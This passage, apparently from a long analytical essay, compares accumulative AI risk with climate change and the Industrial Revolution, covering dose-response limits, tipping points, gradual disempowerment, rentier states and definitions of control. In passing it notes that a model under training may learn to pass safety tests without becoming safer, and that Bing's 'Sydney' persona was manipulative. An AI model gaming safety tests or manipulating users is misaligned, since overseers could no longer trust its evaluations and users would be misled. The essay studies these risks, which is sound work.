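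The scenario is less clear about how much the build-up contributes to the catastrophe. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even without it. The hypothesis holds only if a healthier society would have recovered from the same attack, and the scenario assumes this without showing it.

Permanent collapse is the hardest step to believe. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, pointing to COVID-19. The pandemic showed how quickly a shock can spread, but most economies were growing again within about a year, so it is poor evidence that such shocks are irreversible.

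Kasirzadeh leaves the values of the critical thresholds to later work, describes the mathematics of combining many small risks as unsolved, and hopes that computer simulations will help. Simulations might show which feedbacks matter most, but as with World3, the results would depend on the modellers' assumptions.

### Eight attributes of a long-term problem

Climate change and AI often appear together on lists of long-term problems, though they are long-term in different ways. Ojanen (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Governance Problems*, compares them on eight attributes that affect how governments can deal with them: scientific certainty, spatiality, temporality, linearity, path dependence, accountability, capacity to address the problem, and costs. A rough comparison under the same headings, which draws on other evidence about the two problems, looks like this:

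| Attribute | Climate change | Risks from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific certainty | Strong agreement on the cause and the direction | Experts disagree about how large the danger is |
| Spatiality | Emissions anywhere warm the whole planet | A few companies build the systems and people use them everywhere |
| Temporality | Decades to millennia | Possibly years |
| Linearity | Warming roughly proportional to total CO2, with possible tipping points | Unknown, and harms may amplify one another |
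| Path dependence | Cities, roads and power stations built around fossil fuels | Growing reliance on AI in companies and government |
| Accountability | Billions of emitters, many of them dead | Few developers, but harms that are hard to trace |
| Capacity to address | Substitutes for most uses of fossil fuels | No proven way to control systems more capable than people |
| Costs | Paid now, largely for the benefit of later generations | Benefits forgone, and ground lost to rivals |

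Ojanen finds that climate change involves a more evident conflict between generations than AI does, and might therefore be the harder long-term problem to govern. A voter who pays more for heating today mostly helps people who are not yet born, while someone who accepts slower progress in AI may be protecting themselves, if the danger is only a few years away.

This finding does not mean that AI is the easier problem overall. A conflict between generations makes it harder to motivate people, but a government also has to know what to do, and that looks easier for climate change than for AI. If the danger from AI arrives soon, it is less of a long-term problem and more of an urgent one.

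Ojanen also argues that climate change and AI could both end in lock-in, where earlier choices make it very hard or impossible to change course. Climate tipping points could cause this, and so could misaligned advanced AI. Since nobody knows exactly where the point of lock-in lies in either case, Ojanen favours precaution for both. This argument relies only on the possibility of lock-in, so it applies even if AI harm doesn't build up at a roughly predictable rate.

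### The dose and the response

For carbon dioxide there is such a rate. In its sixth assessment report (2021), the IPCC estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 raises the global temperature by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The relationship is close to a straight line, so for *E* billion tonnes

warming in °C = 0.45 × *E* / 1,000.

Emitting 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year for ten years adds about 0.18°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.11°C to 0.25°C. Actual emissions are slightly higher. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of climate scientists, expects 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, as ZDFheute reported in *"Global Carbon Project": Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). Ten years at that rate would add about 0.19°C.

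The formula also roughly matches past warming. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of CO2 between 1850 and 2019, which by the formula should have caused 1.08°C of warming. The measured figure is about 1.1°C. This is only a partial check, because scientists used the temperature record to estimate the 0.45, and other gases and particles in the air have also affected the temperature.

Kasirzadeh remarks that each emission seems minor, and we can use the formula to calculate how much warming such emissions add up to. A coal power station that emits 5 million tonnes a year for 40 years produces 0.2 billion tonnes in its lifetime and warms the planet by about 0.00009°C, which is too little for any thermometer to detect. But 2,000 such power stations produce 400 billion tonnes and cause the same 0.18°C of warming. We can calculate each station's share from its emissions, without having to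 find its effect in the weather. The share is the same whichever country the station is in, and whether it burns its coal this decade or next.

Scientists can use the same number to set an emissions budget. According to ZDFheute, the world can emit only about 150 billion tonnes more if it is to keep long-term warming to 1.5°C, and at the current rate that would last about three and a half years.

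### Why computing power gives no such number

An equivalent formula for AI would set harm equal to a constant, *k*, multiplied by a measured dose. The obvious dose is the computing power used to train a model, which developers already count. Language models get better at predicting text in a fairly regular way as this computing power increases. That is a dose-response relationship, but the response is performance, and the step from performance to harm is missing.

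A tonne of CO2 emitted in 2026 warms the planet about as much as a tonne emitted in 1990, but the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year as training methods improve. A limit on computing power that caught every dangerous model in one year could therefore miss equally dangerous ones a few years later.

Testing ability directly would avoid this problem, but the same ability does different amounts of harm in different places, and sometimes does good. The models that broke into outside organisations in July 2026 could not have done so from a computer with no network connection. A model that finds security holes can help an attacker use them or an engineer repair them first. So *k* varies from one use to the next, and for many uses even its sign is uncertain, whereas more CO2 always means more warming.

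Gradual harms are harder still to measure. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checks the replies one at a time finds nothing wrong. Over many sessions, though, the chatbot may learn which explanations the person accepts and make other views harder to consider.

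Even a reviewer who saw the whole history could not be sure what caused what. If a person becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. Averages can also hide harm. If 900 of 1,000 users become happier by 1 point on some scale and the other 100 become less happy by 9 points, the average change is zero. Something similar may happen with social media. Li and colleagues cite research in which heavier use went with feeling better for some adolescents, worse for others, and no different for the rest.

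If Kasirzadeh is right that the danger comes from how the harms interact, researchers could not add the harms up as they can tonnes of CO2, even with a reliable number for each kind. Her five groups of risks form ten pairs, and each pair might need a number of its own.

The contrast with climate science is real but partial. The formula doesn't predict how much people will choose to emit, and economists disagree widely about how much damage a degree of warming does. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who knows which physical laws every air molecule must obey but says that "there is no equivalent for human beings". Climate forecasts become uncertain where they depend on what people do, and forecasts of AI harm depend on that at almost every step.

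None of this is evidence that AI harm is small, and Li and colleagues make the same point about the difficulty of seeing, attributing and measuring it. But it does limit how regulators can use a count of computing power. The count can help them decide which models to examine more closely, as a doctor uses age to decide whom to screen. Nobody can say how much more computing power the world can safely use, so the count can't serve as a budget.

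### Tipping points and capability thresholds

The closest climate parallel to the end of Kasirzadeh's scenario is a tipping point, a threshold past which a system's own feedbacks carry it to a new state that is hard to reverse. Change that follows a straight line has no such threshold. The IPCC says that abrupt changes, such as much faster melting of the Antarctic ice sheet or the dieback of forests, "cannot be ruled out" and become more likely as the planet warms. It expects the Atlantic circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, to weaken this century, but has medium confidence that the circulation will not collapse abruptly before 2100. A collapse would make Europe drier and shift the tropical rain belt south.

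A simple sum shows why feedback can produce a threshold. Suppose that each unit of change causes a further *f* units, which cause *f*² more, and so on. When *f* is below 1, the total change per original unit is 1 / (1 − *f*). The total is twice the original change when *f* is 0.5, ten times when it is 0.9, and a hundred times when it is 0.99. When *f* is 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the change continues until something else stops it. A system can therefore look stable for a long time while *f* slowly rises, then respond strongly to a small push. This is the mathematical core of the accumulative hypothesis. The mathematics is sound, but nobody has shown that *f* is rising towards 1 for the societies in the scenario.

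AI companies also speak of thresholds, but in a different sense from climate tipping points. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, defined levels of ability at which the company would have to adopt stronger safeguards. One level covered models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. Anthropic chose that line and could move it, and a model crossing it does not in itself change anything in the world.

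A capability threshold is more like the 1.5°C target than the collapse of an ice sheet. Governments agreed on 1.5°C because the risks rise with temperature and they had to draw a line somewhere. Such a line can be very useful, but people who cross it without incident may wrongly conclude that there was never any danger.

AI could have true tipping points. AI systems that speed up AI research could make the next systems better at it, creating a feedback with its own feedback factor, *f*. Dependence on AI could be another feedback, if each task that people hand over makes the others harder to take back. Scientists can estimate climate feedbacks from physics and records of past climates, while AI researchers have only a few years of data from systems that keep changing.

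*Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, a forum post, charts dates for climate tipping points above prediction-market forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means a system that can, among other things, pass for human in a two-hour interrogation and assemble a model car. The post places a possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation between 2037 and 2055, much earlier than the IPCC thinks likely, and calls that range particularly speculative. The chart helps readers decide what to worry about first. But AGI in this sense is an achievement rather than a tipping point, because people might well still be able to switch off a system that had passed all these tests.

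### Speed and reaction

*Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* warns in its abstract that dangers from AI may arrive faster than many effects of climate change. The climate responds slowly even to sharp cuts in emissions. According to the IPCC, the effect of such cuts on global temperature would begin to stand out from natural variation within about 20 years. By contrast, Amodei's warning about AI agents covered no more than the year ahead.

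The idea that small harms can add up to a large one still applies despite this difference, but people can't expect to have decades to notice the build-up. Kasirzadeh's image of the boiling frog, for a danger that grows too gradually to alarm anyone, may give the wrong impression, because a three-year build-up that seems gradual to a computer scientist is abrupt for a parliament. The speed also has an advantage, because the results of an AI policy could show up quickly. A company can withdraw a bad model in an afternoon, unless people have already downloaded copies, while sea level would take centuries or more to fall again even if people removed CO2 from the air on a large scale.

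The atmosphere also doesn't adapt to what people do about climate change, although oil companies may lobby and cheat. A wind farm that replaces a coal plant avoids as much CO2 in its tenth year as in its first, if the coal plant would have run just as hard. By contrast, an attacker who uses AI will look for a way past each new defence, and a model under training may learn to pass a safety test without becoming safer. Antibiotic resistance is a better parallel for this part of the problem. Doctors have to expect a drug that works today to work less well later, and regulators should probably expect the same of tests for AI.

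People can also resist AI before the harm has built up. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh for leaving this out. In Jedlička's reading, her scenario contains only feedbacks that make things worse, as if society would not resist its own decline. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to more recent hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and Hollywood writers' demands for rules on AI. Events will also unfold differently across countries. The European Union, for example, may be better placed than the United States to cushion the loss of jobs.

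The criticism is largely fair but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though in her account governments respond with more surveillance. She also draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for partial recoveries. Resistance doesn't always slow a technology down. Jedlička admits that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and expects that conflict over AI could itself become a major disruption, even before very advanced systems exist.

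The accumulative hypothesis therefore describes something that could happen, but it is not a projection. Scientists can use physics to predict how another 400 billion tonnes of CO2 will affect the climate, and that effect doesn't depend on what people think about it. The effect of another ten years of AI is harder to predict because it depends partly on how alarmed people become in the first five.

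### Substitutes and benefits

Most people who burn fossil fuels want heat, light or transport, and would accept them from another source. In Technology Networks' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025), the climate researcher Glen Peters says there is now strong evidence that clean technologies reduce emissions at a competitive cost. By 2025, 35 countries had cut their emissions while their economies grew, twice as many as a decade earlier.

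The substitute for a dangerous AI system is much less clear. A narrower program may be enough for some tasks, since a translation tool doesn't need to be able to run a company. But often the useful ability is also the dangerous one, as with finding security holes. Russell's machines that are uncertain about their objective would be a true substitute, doing the same work with less danger, if engineers could build them to the same standard. Solar panels were in a similar position in the 1970s, when they worked but cost far too much for most uses. The analogy still supports funding research into safer designs, because a cheap alternative makes restraint much easier, but the climate record can't show that the research will succeed.

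Even with good substitutes, total emissions are still rising, by about 1% in 2026. Emissions from fossil fuels alone are on course to fall by 0.4%, but ZDFheute reports that this is mostly because of a drop in oil use, which researchers attribute to the war in Iran.

The benefits of AI are tied more closely to its dangers than the benefits of fossil fuels are to climate change. CO2 is a by-product, and a power company that could capture it cheaply would still have electricity to sell. Some harms from AI are also by-products, such as the security holes in a program that an AI system wrote. Others come from what the customer is paying for. A company may buy software to do its accountants' work so that it no longer needs accountants. If many companies replace workers in this way, people may lose their income and with it some of their influence, a risk known as gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional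 Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that this danger is hard to manage at its source, because the capable AI that creates it is "largely desirable". Most of the work would have to come later, in how societies introduce the technology and make sure that people's needs are still met.

This difference strengthens one part of the climate comparison. Decisions that are sensible for each person can still produce a result that few of them want, and they are harder to resist when the benefits are large and immediate. Li and colleagues cite research in which people used an AI companion for a week and felt less lonely just after using it. A user who notices that benefit has a good reason to continue, whatever the effects of ten years of use might be.

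The difference also means that AI policy has no equivalent of the net-zero goal in climate policy. The warming that CO2 causes rises in a straight line with total emissions, so stopping it requires net zero, where people remove as much CO2 from the air as they add. No comparable relationship implies that the world should aim for zero AI, or for any other particular amount.

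## The Industrial Revolution and an economy that needs people less, 2010 to 2026

A company that replaces its accountants with software is treating them roughly as mill owners treated Britain's handloom weavers. Cloth became cheap and hand weaving almost disappeared as a trade, but the weavers' great-grandchildren lived much better than the weavers had. Both people who expect societies to adapt to AI and people who fear an upheaval that nobody chooses cite this history. They mostly agree about the facts but disagree about why industrial society came to benefit its workers, and whether it would have done so if it had not needed their work.

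### Four decades to electrify a factory

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for adaptation. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform most work, but over decades, because the pace depends much more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly the technology improves.

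In a conversation that O'Reilly wrote up, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a capability, companies turn it into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally whole industries, and sometimes laws, adapt. This last stage takes the longest, and a better model does little to speed it up.

Their main historical example is the electric motor. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. According to David (1990), electricity drove only about 5% of the machinery in American factories in 1899, and its share took roughly two more decades to reach half. David wrote that people in 1900 might well have remarked that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

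The delay had practical causes. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. When owners first tried electricity, they often just attached motors to sections of the same shafting, which gained them little. Tearing out a plant that still worked made no financial sense. In the 1920s, when companies were building many new factories, they began to give each machine its own motor. Without the shafts, they could put up lighter single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the others.

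David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, show how much difference this made. American manufacturers' output from given amounts of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over a decade, growth of 1% a year raises output from the same inputs by about 10%, while 5% a year raises it by 63%.

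In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor draw a reassuring lesson for safety from this kind of history. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers create it, so governments and companies have many opportunities to intervene. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

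The analogy usually leaves out the labour shortage in David and Wright's history. More than a million Europeans a year had been moving to the United States before 1914, but the war interrupted this and Congress then restricted immigration. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers had good reason to reorganise their factories around fewer, steadier workers, and those workers shared in the gains. So this favourite example of successful adaptation comes from a decade when labour was unusually scarce, and AI would tend to make it less scarce.

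### How far AI had spread by late 2026

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls AI the fastest-diffusing technology in human history, because generative systems reached hundreds of millions of users within a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to all its users overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

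In a 2025 talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cited figures that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. His slides listed the resulting gain in labour productivity as 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This range follows from assuming that people are 25% more productive while using it.

Figures from late 2026 still fit this picture fairly well for the economy as a whole. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. AI is spreading faster than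 electric motors did, as far as shares of businesses can be compared with shares of horsepower, but it has not yet transformed the economy.

Firms differ widely from these averages. The Census figure is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. AI companies don't have old equipment to replace first, as factories did when they switched to electric power.

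Past delays are also a doubtful guide to future ones, because the delays have been getting shorter. An IMF article (2025) notes that the productivity gains from information technology were unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early impact of steam, and concludes that societies have become better at exploiting new technologies.

Modest productivity figures can't settle the argument, because both sides predicted them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that people who expect rapid change see the present lag as normal, even for a technology that later proves transformative. They expect the lag to end when AI systems can learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that slow their own adoption. Electrification was slow because people had to redesign factories around the electric motor. If AI can do this kind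 of redesign itself, the same delay would not apply, and adoption figures from before that point would give little warning of the change. The blogger oliviahelens argues similarly in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims are easier to check, such as their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating isn't necessarily against one's interests, so this result doesn't strictly refute the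 prediction about persuasion, but it makes that prediction look much weaker.

They also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The evidence for such self-improvement is mixed. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Google DeepMind said in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, but a month later its chief called self-improvement a major factor in recent gains.

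A slow transition to AI could still leave people dependent on it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan describes a fairly near future where chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. A company that reached this point in 2045 instead of 2030 would have had longer to prepare, but its executives would be just as dependent.

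### Sixty years of growth before wages caught up

Cosma Shalizi had used the same history to opposite effect 15 years earlier. Science fiction writers and some technologists expect a "singularity", a point at which technology changes so fast that nobody can foresee what comes next. In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi wrote that the singularity had already happened, as the Industrial Revolution, and was over by the end of 1918.

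Shalizi argues that the period had the expected features. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses failed to predict it. Society, ecology and people's ways of thinking changed profoundly. Most importantly for AI, the period created "vast, inhuman distributed systems" for processing information, namely markets and modern bureaucracies. In his account, these systems treat people as disposable, including the people who make them up, and keep drawing in more of the world. He avoids saying they have a purpose, because they aren't intelligent in the way people are.

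He also calls the idea "semi-crank", and a list of resemblances can't show that AI will follow the same course. But the post is a useful corrective to the assumption that a transition with a precedent must be gentle. The English moved from villages into Manchester without any parliament voting for it. If the Industrial Revolution was a singularity, though, humanity survived it and became much richer.

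Friedrich Engels complained in 1845 that machines and factories had ruined the lives of the English working class. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compared wages with production and found some support for his complaint. Output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage rose by only 12%, so wages fell by nearly a quarter relative to output per worker. The rate of profit doubled, and profits took a growing share of national income.

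Allen argues that new machinery made capital more valuable, which raised profits, and owners invested the profits in more machinery. Wages began to keep pace with output per worker after the middle of the nineteenth century. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. From 1780 to 1900, output per worker grew to about 2.8 times its starting level and wages to about 2.5 times theirs, so most of the gap had closed by 1900.

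The size of the gap is disputed. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank that favours technological innovation, cites newer estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, in which wages rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker by only 16%. On these figures, workers gained little mainly because output per worker grew slowly. Crafts's period ends two decades earlier than Allen's, before growth picked up, so the two sets of estimates conflict less than they seem to. Rapid population growth probably also held wages down.

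A weaver who was 20 in 1780 would have been 80 by the time Allen's pause ended. Societies did adapt, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to again, but many of the people who were harmed died before the benefits came. And wages caught up in an economy where factory owners had to hire more people to expand.

### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen without that need. It argues that people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system ever schemes to take over. In this account, economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these institutions also depend on human work and thought at every level, so they can't keep functioning if they neglect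 people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century around 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Farmers, shippers, baristas and their customers don't need to care about each other for people to be able to reliably buy coffee. The suppliers earn a living by providing it, and the customers have money because they are paid for their own work.

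Earlier machines automated particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, the money that now goes to workers will go elsewhere. Competition would push companies to replace workers with AI systems, which can be copied, don't tire, and involve no payroll taxes or minimum wage. People would also have less reason to spend years training for work that a machine may soon do, which would speed up the replacement.

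Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay comfortable but matter less. Suppose household spending doubled while the economy grew twentyfold. Households would be richer, but their share of spending would fall from 70% to 7%, and companies would give them correspondingly less attention. In the absolute kind, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

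Wages might give no warning. In a simplified model that the paper borrows from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while machines take over most tasks, then collapse shortly before machines take over the last ones. The rise is plausible because the few tasks that still need a person become bottlenecks, and employers will pay a lot to get them done.

Culture depends on people in a different way. Recipes and crafts spread because they help the people who adopt them. Harmful ideas spread too, but an ideology that destroys its followers eventually has no one left to spread it. This limit weakens once AI systems can create ideas, pass them on and act on them. An early, fairly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the stories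 became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

People might also make more art than ever while having less influence on the culture around them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

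States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need was a main reason governments became more responsive. A government that wants a productive workforce has to educate it, and one that wants a loyal army can't treat soldiers' families too badly. Even a dictator relies on police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could supply the revenue, the surveillance and eventually the force instead. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

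Kulveit and colleagues point out that influence between the three systems can work in either direction. A democratic state might regulate companies that no longer needed workers, but those companies might also influence the state. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape both public policy and public attitudes. Companies with huge profits from AI could do the same, and then use the favourable rules to earn more.

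Fixing one system can also put more strain on another. If AI eliminates most wages, a government can tax the profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it, and the state could threaten to cut them off. The solution works only as long as the state acts in their interest, which it would have less reason to do once it no longer relied on their taxes.

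### Oil states and the value of being needed

Kulveit and colleagues use countries that depend on oil revenue as a real example of states that don't need their citizens' taxes. Political scientists call them rentier states because their governments get their money from rents, meaning income from owning a resource, rather than from taxing what people produce. Some of these governments collect little tax and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. This is the political side of the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be worse governed than their wealth would suggest. AI profits could fund governments in the same way.

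The comparison is stronger than a resemblance because it has a clear mechanism, but the outcome varies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and has remained one. Countries that get rich from AI after building strong institutions may be more like Norway than Saudi Arabia. But Norway still needs its people as nurses, teachers, engineers and taxpayers, so its history doesn't show what happens when a state needs hardly anyone.

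The Gulf states also raise a difficulty for the paper's main argument. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar but have far less power than its citizens, many of whom the economy could easily do without. Plantation owners in the American South could not have grown cotton without enslaved people, but this dependence gave enslaved people very few rights. Being needed is evidently not enough by itself, but it helps people when they are also hard to replace and free to refuse work. This narrows the argument but leaves it just as relevant to AI, because AI would make almost everyone easier to replace.

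### Ownership, votes and AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay rich without working if everyone had a share in the companies that profit from AI, or received a basic income. But they doubt that people would keep their influence. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

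The example is also partly reassuring, because it shows that a class can decline for generations without suffering much. Landowners dominated British governments until late in the nineteenth century, and many of their descendants are still wealthy. But the people who replaced them owned a lot of property themselves, so they had reasons to respect it. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have considered the possibility that people become too weak to protect their property rights at all.

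Votes are a better answer, because nobody has to work to have one. Pensioners produce little and pay less tax than workers, but governments in most democracies treat them rather well. This seems to be strong evidence against the idea that states serve only those they need, but it is not fully reassuring, because workers have pensioners for parents and expect to become pensioners. The officials who pay the pensions, and the police who would have to put down a protest about them, also have families.

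Kulveit and colleagues worry more that elections will come to decide very little than that anyone will abolish them. They recommend faster and more representative democratic processes, but add that more direct democracy might expose the state to AI's effects on culture. If people get their views largely through AI systems, giving those views more weight doesn't necessarily give people more control.

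Perhaps AI could also represent people. An assistant that understood its user's interests, read every contract and negotiated as fast as any company's software would remove much of the disadvantage. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes research on such delegates. The idea resembles Christiano's reply to Critch that aligning each system with its owner would prevent the worst outcomes. But even a good negotiator needs something to offer. A union's lawyer is effective because the members can stop working, while a delegate for people whose work nobody needs would have to rely on their property, their votes or the other side's goodwill. Users would also need a way to know that the delegate was working for them and not for the company that sold it.

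Each of these answers has some value, and together they might work for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest others, such as taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, since countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't, and they admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan. They describe mechanisms without forecasting how quickly any of this would happen or how much automation it would take.

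Narayanan starts from an opposing view but reaches partly similar conclusions. In his slides, he advises people to "worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence", and to protect a free press and fair labour markets. The two camps disagree more about whether such measures would be enough than about whether they are a good idea.

### What it means to be in control

If people can be disempowered without any AI system seizing power, then "loss of control" needs a definition that covers this. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize most writing on the subject for never defining control. Researchers usually mean control over an AI system, such as the ability to constrain what it does. Chin and colleagues instead define control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them, or "set and get goals" for short. In their example,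 a farmer who has an excellent harvest but can't cook will still go hungry.

Their definition shifts attention from AI itself to things people rely on, such as the food supply, friendships and public services. It also implies that people can lose control without AI gaining any. Suppose cheap AI tools let people send a welfare office millions of plausible false claims. The staff could no longer get money to those who need it, even though no AI would be running the office.

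Chin and colleagues set out four conditions for being in control. People must be able to set and revise goals. They need a working control loop, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do, and act. Wiener's bottle factory, for instance, failed because its owner noticed the unsold stock too late. People also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the parts of the system that act for them must pursue compatible goals.

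The requirement for capacity comes from cybernetics, where the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called it the law of requisite variety. Suppose a regulator faces *D* different disturbances and has *R* different responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

number of possible outcomes ≥ *D* / *R*.

A regulator with 3 responses to 12 kinds of disturbance can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than 4. It needs 12 responses to guarantee a single acceptable outcome. For example, a heating system can keep a house comfortable in January but not in a heatwave.

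For AI, this suggests that a government with a fixed set of slow procedures will lose control of an economy that produces new situations faster than the government can respond. This can happen even if the regulator is intelligent and the companies aren't hostile. The law also suggests giving the regulator more responses, possibly with AI of its own, or reducing the number of situations it has to deal with.

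Under this broad definition, Chin and colleagues say, people can lose some control to AI far below the level of superintelligence, and such losses have long been possible. A city that can't get its rubbish collected has lost some control. They therefore treat control as a matter of degree, which depends on who has it and how important the goal is. A dictator's new surveillance system, for example, may give the dictator more control and the public less. But a term that covers both uncollected rubbish and the permanent disempowerment of humanity can't convey how serious a particular loss is, so anyone who uses it has to say how much control people have lost and whether they could regain it.

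### How the factory laws came about

Britain regained some control over its factories in a way that illustrates both the law of variety and the importance of labour. In 1833 Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited the hours of older children, and appointed four inspectors to cover roughly 3,000 mills. In 1847 it limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. Some owners responded by working them in relays, with staggered shifts and breaks, so that an inspector could hardly tell how long anyone had worked.

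In 1850 Parliament made factory law easier to enforce without hiring an inspector for every mill. It required women and teenagers to work within fixed hours, so an inspector who found one of them at a machine late in the evening knew at once that the owner was breaking the law. In Ashby's terms, Parliament reduced the variety of what the inspectors had to control. In exchange, the owners got an extra half-hour of work a day.

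*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* takes a hopeful lesson from industrialisation, that institutions and safeguards determine what a technology does to society. But somebody needed the power to create those safeguards. In the summer of 1842, strikers in Lancashire and beyond shut down mills by knocking the plugs out of the boilers. Their immediate demands largely failed, but they showed governments what would happen if workers stopped working. The ten-hour law, which covered women and teenagers, also helped many of the men who worked beside them, because mills couldn't easily run with the men alone.

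Factory workers owed their protection partly to strikes, but also a good deal to evangelical campaigners and to landowners in Parliament who disliked the manufacturers. Few of the workers could vote when Parliament passed the Factory Acts of 1833 and 1847, and small children could hardly organise. Parliament had even passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, though cattle have no bargaining power. So people with power do sometimes protect those without it. But the protection tends to stop where it gets expensive, as it does for cattle, and it depends on powerful people who care. Landowners could take the side of mill children because they had seats in Parliament. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, hardly anyone would have the power to do the same.

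Workers still have some leverage when they strike. O'Reilly cites the Hollywood screenwriters, who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios settled after almost five months because they still needed scripts and had no other good way to get them.

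## Climate and environmental policy as a template for governing AI, 2018 to 2026

People looking for ways to govern AI dangers that cross borders have turned to environmental policy, which offers scientific panels, treaties, impact statements and caps on pollution. AI versions of most of these now exist, at least as proposals. There is stronger evidence that a design was borrowed if a document by its designers names their model, or if it has a feature they would have been unlikely to choose without that model. Resemblance alone doesn't show where a design came from, because governments convened experts and assessed risks long before anyone worried about the climate.

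### From the IPCC to the UN's AI panel

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It assesses published research but does none of its own, and its reports are supposed to be what it calls "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

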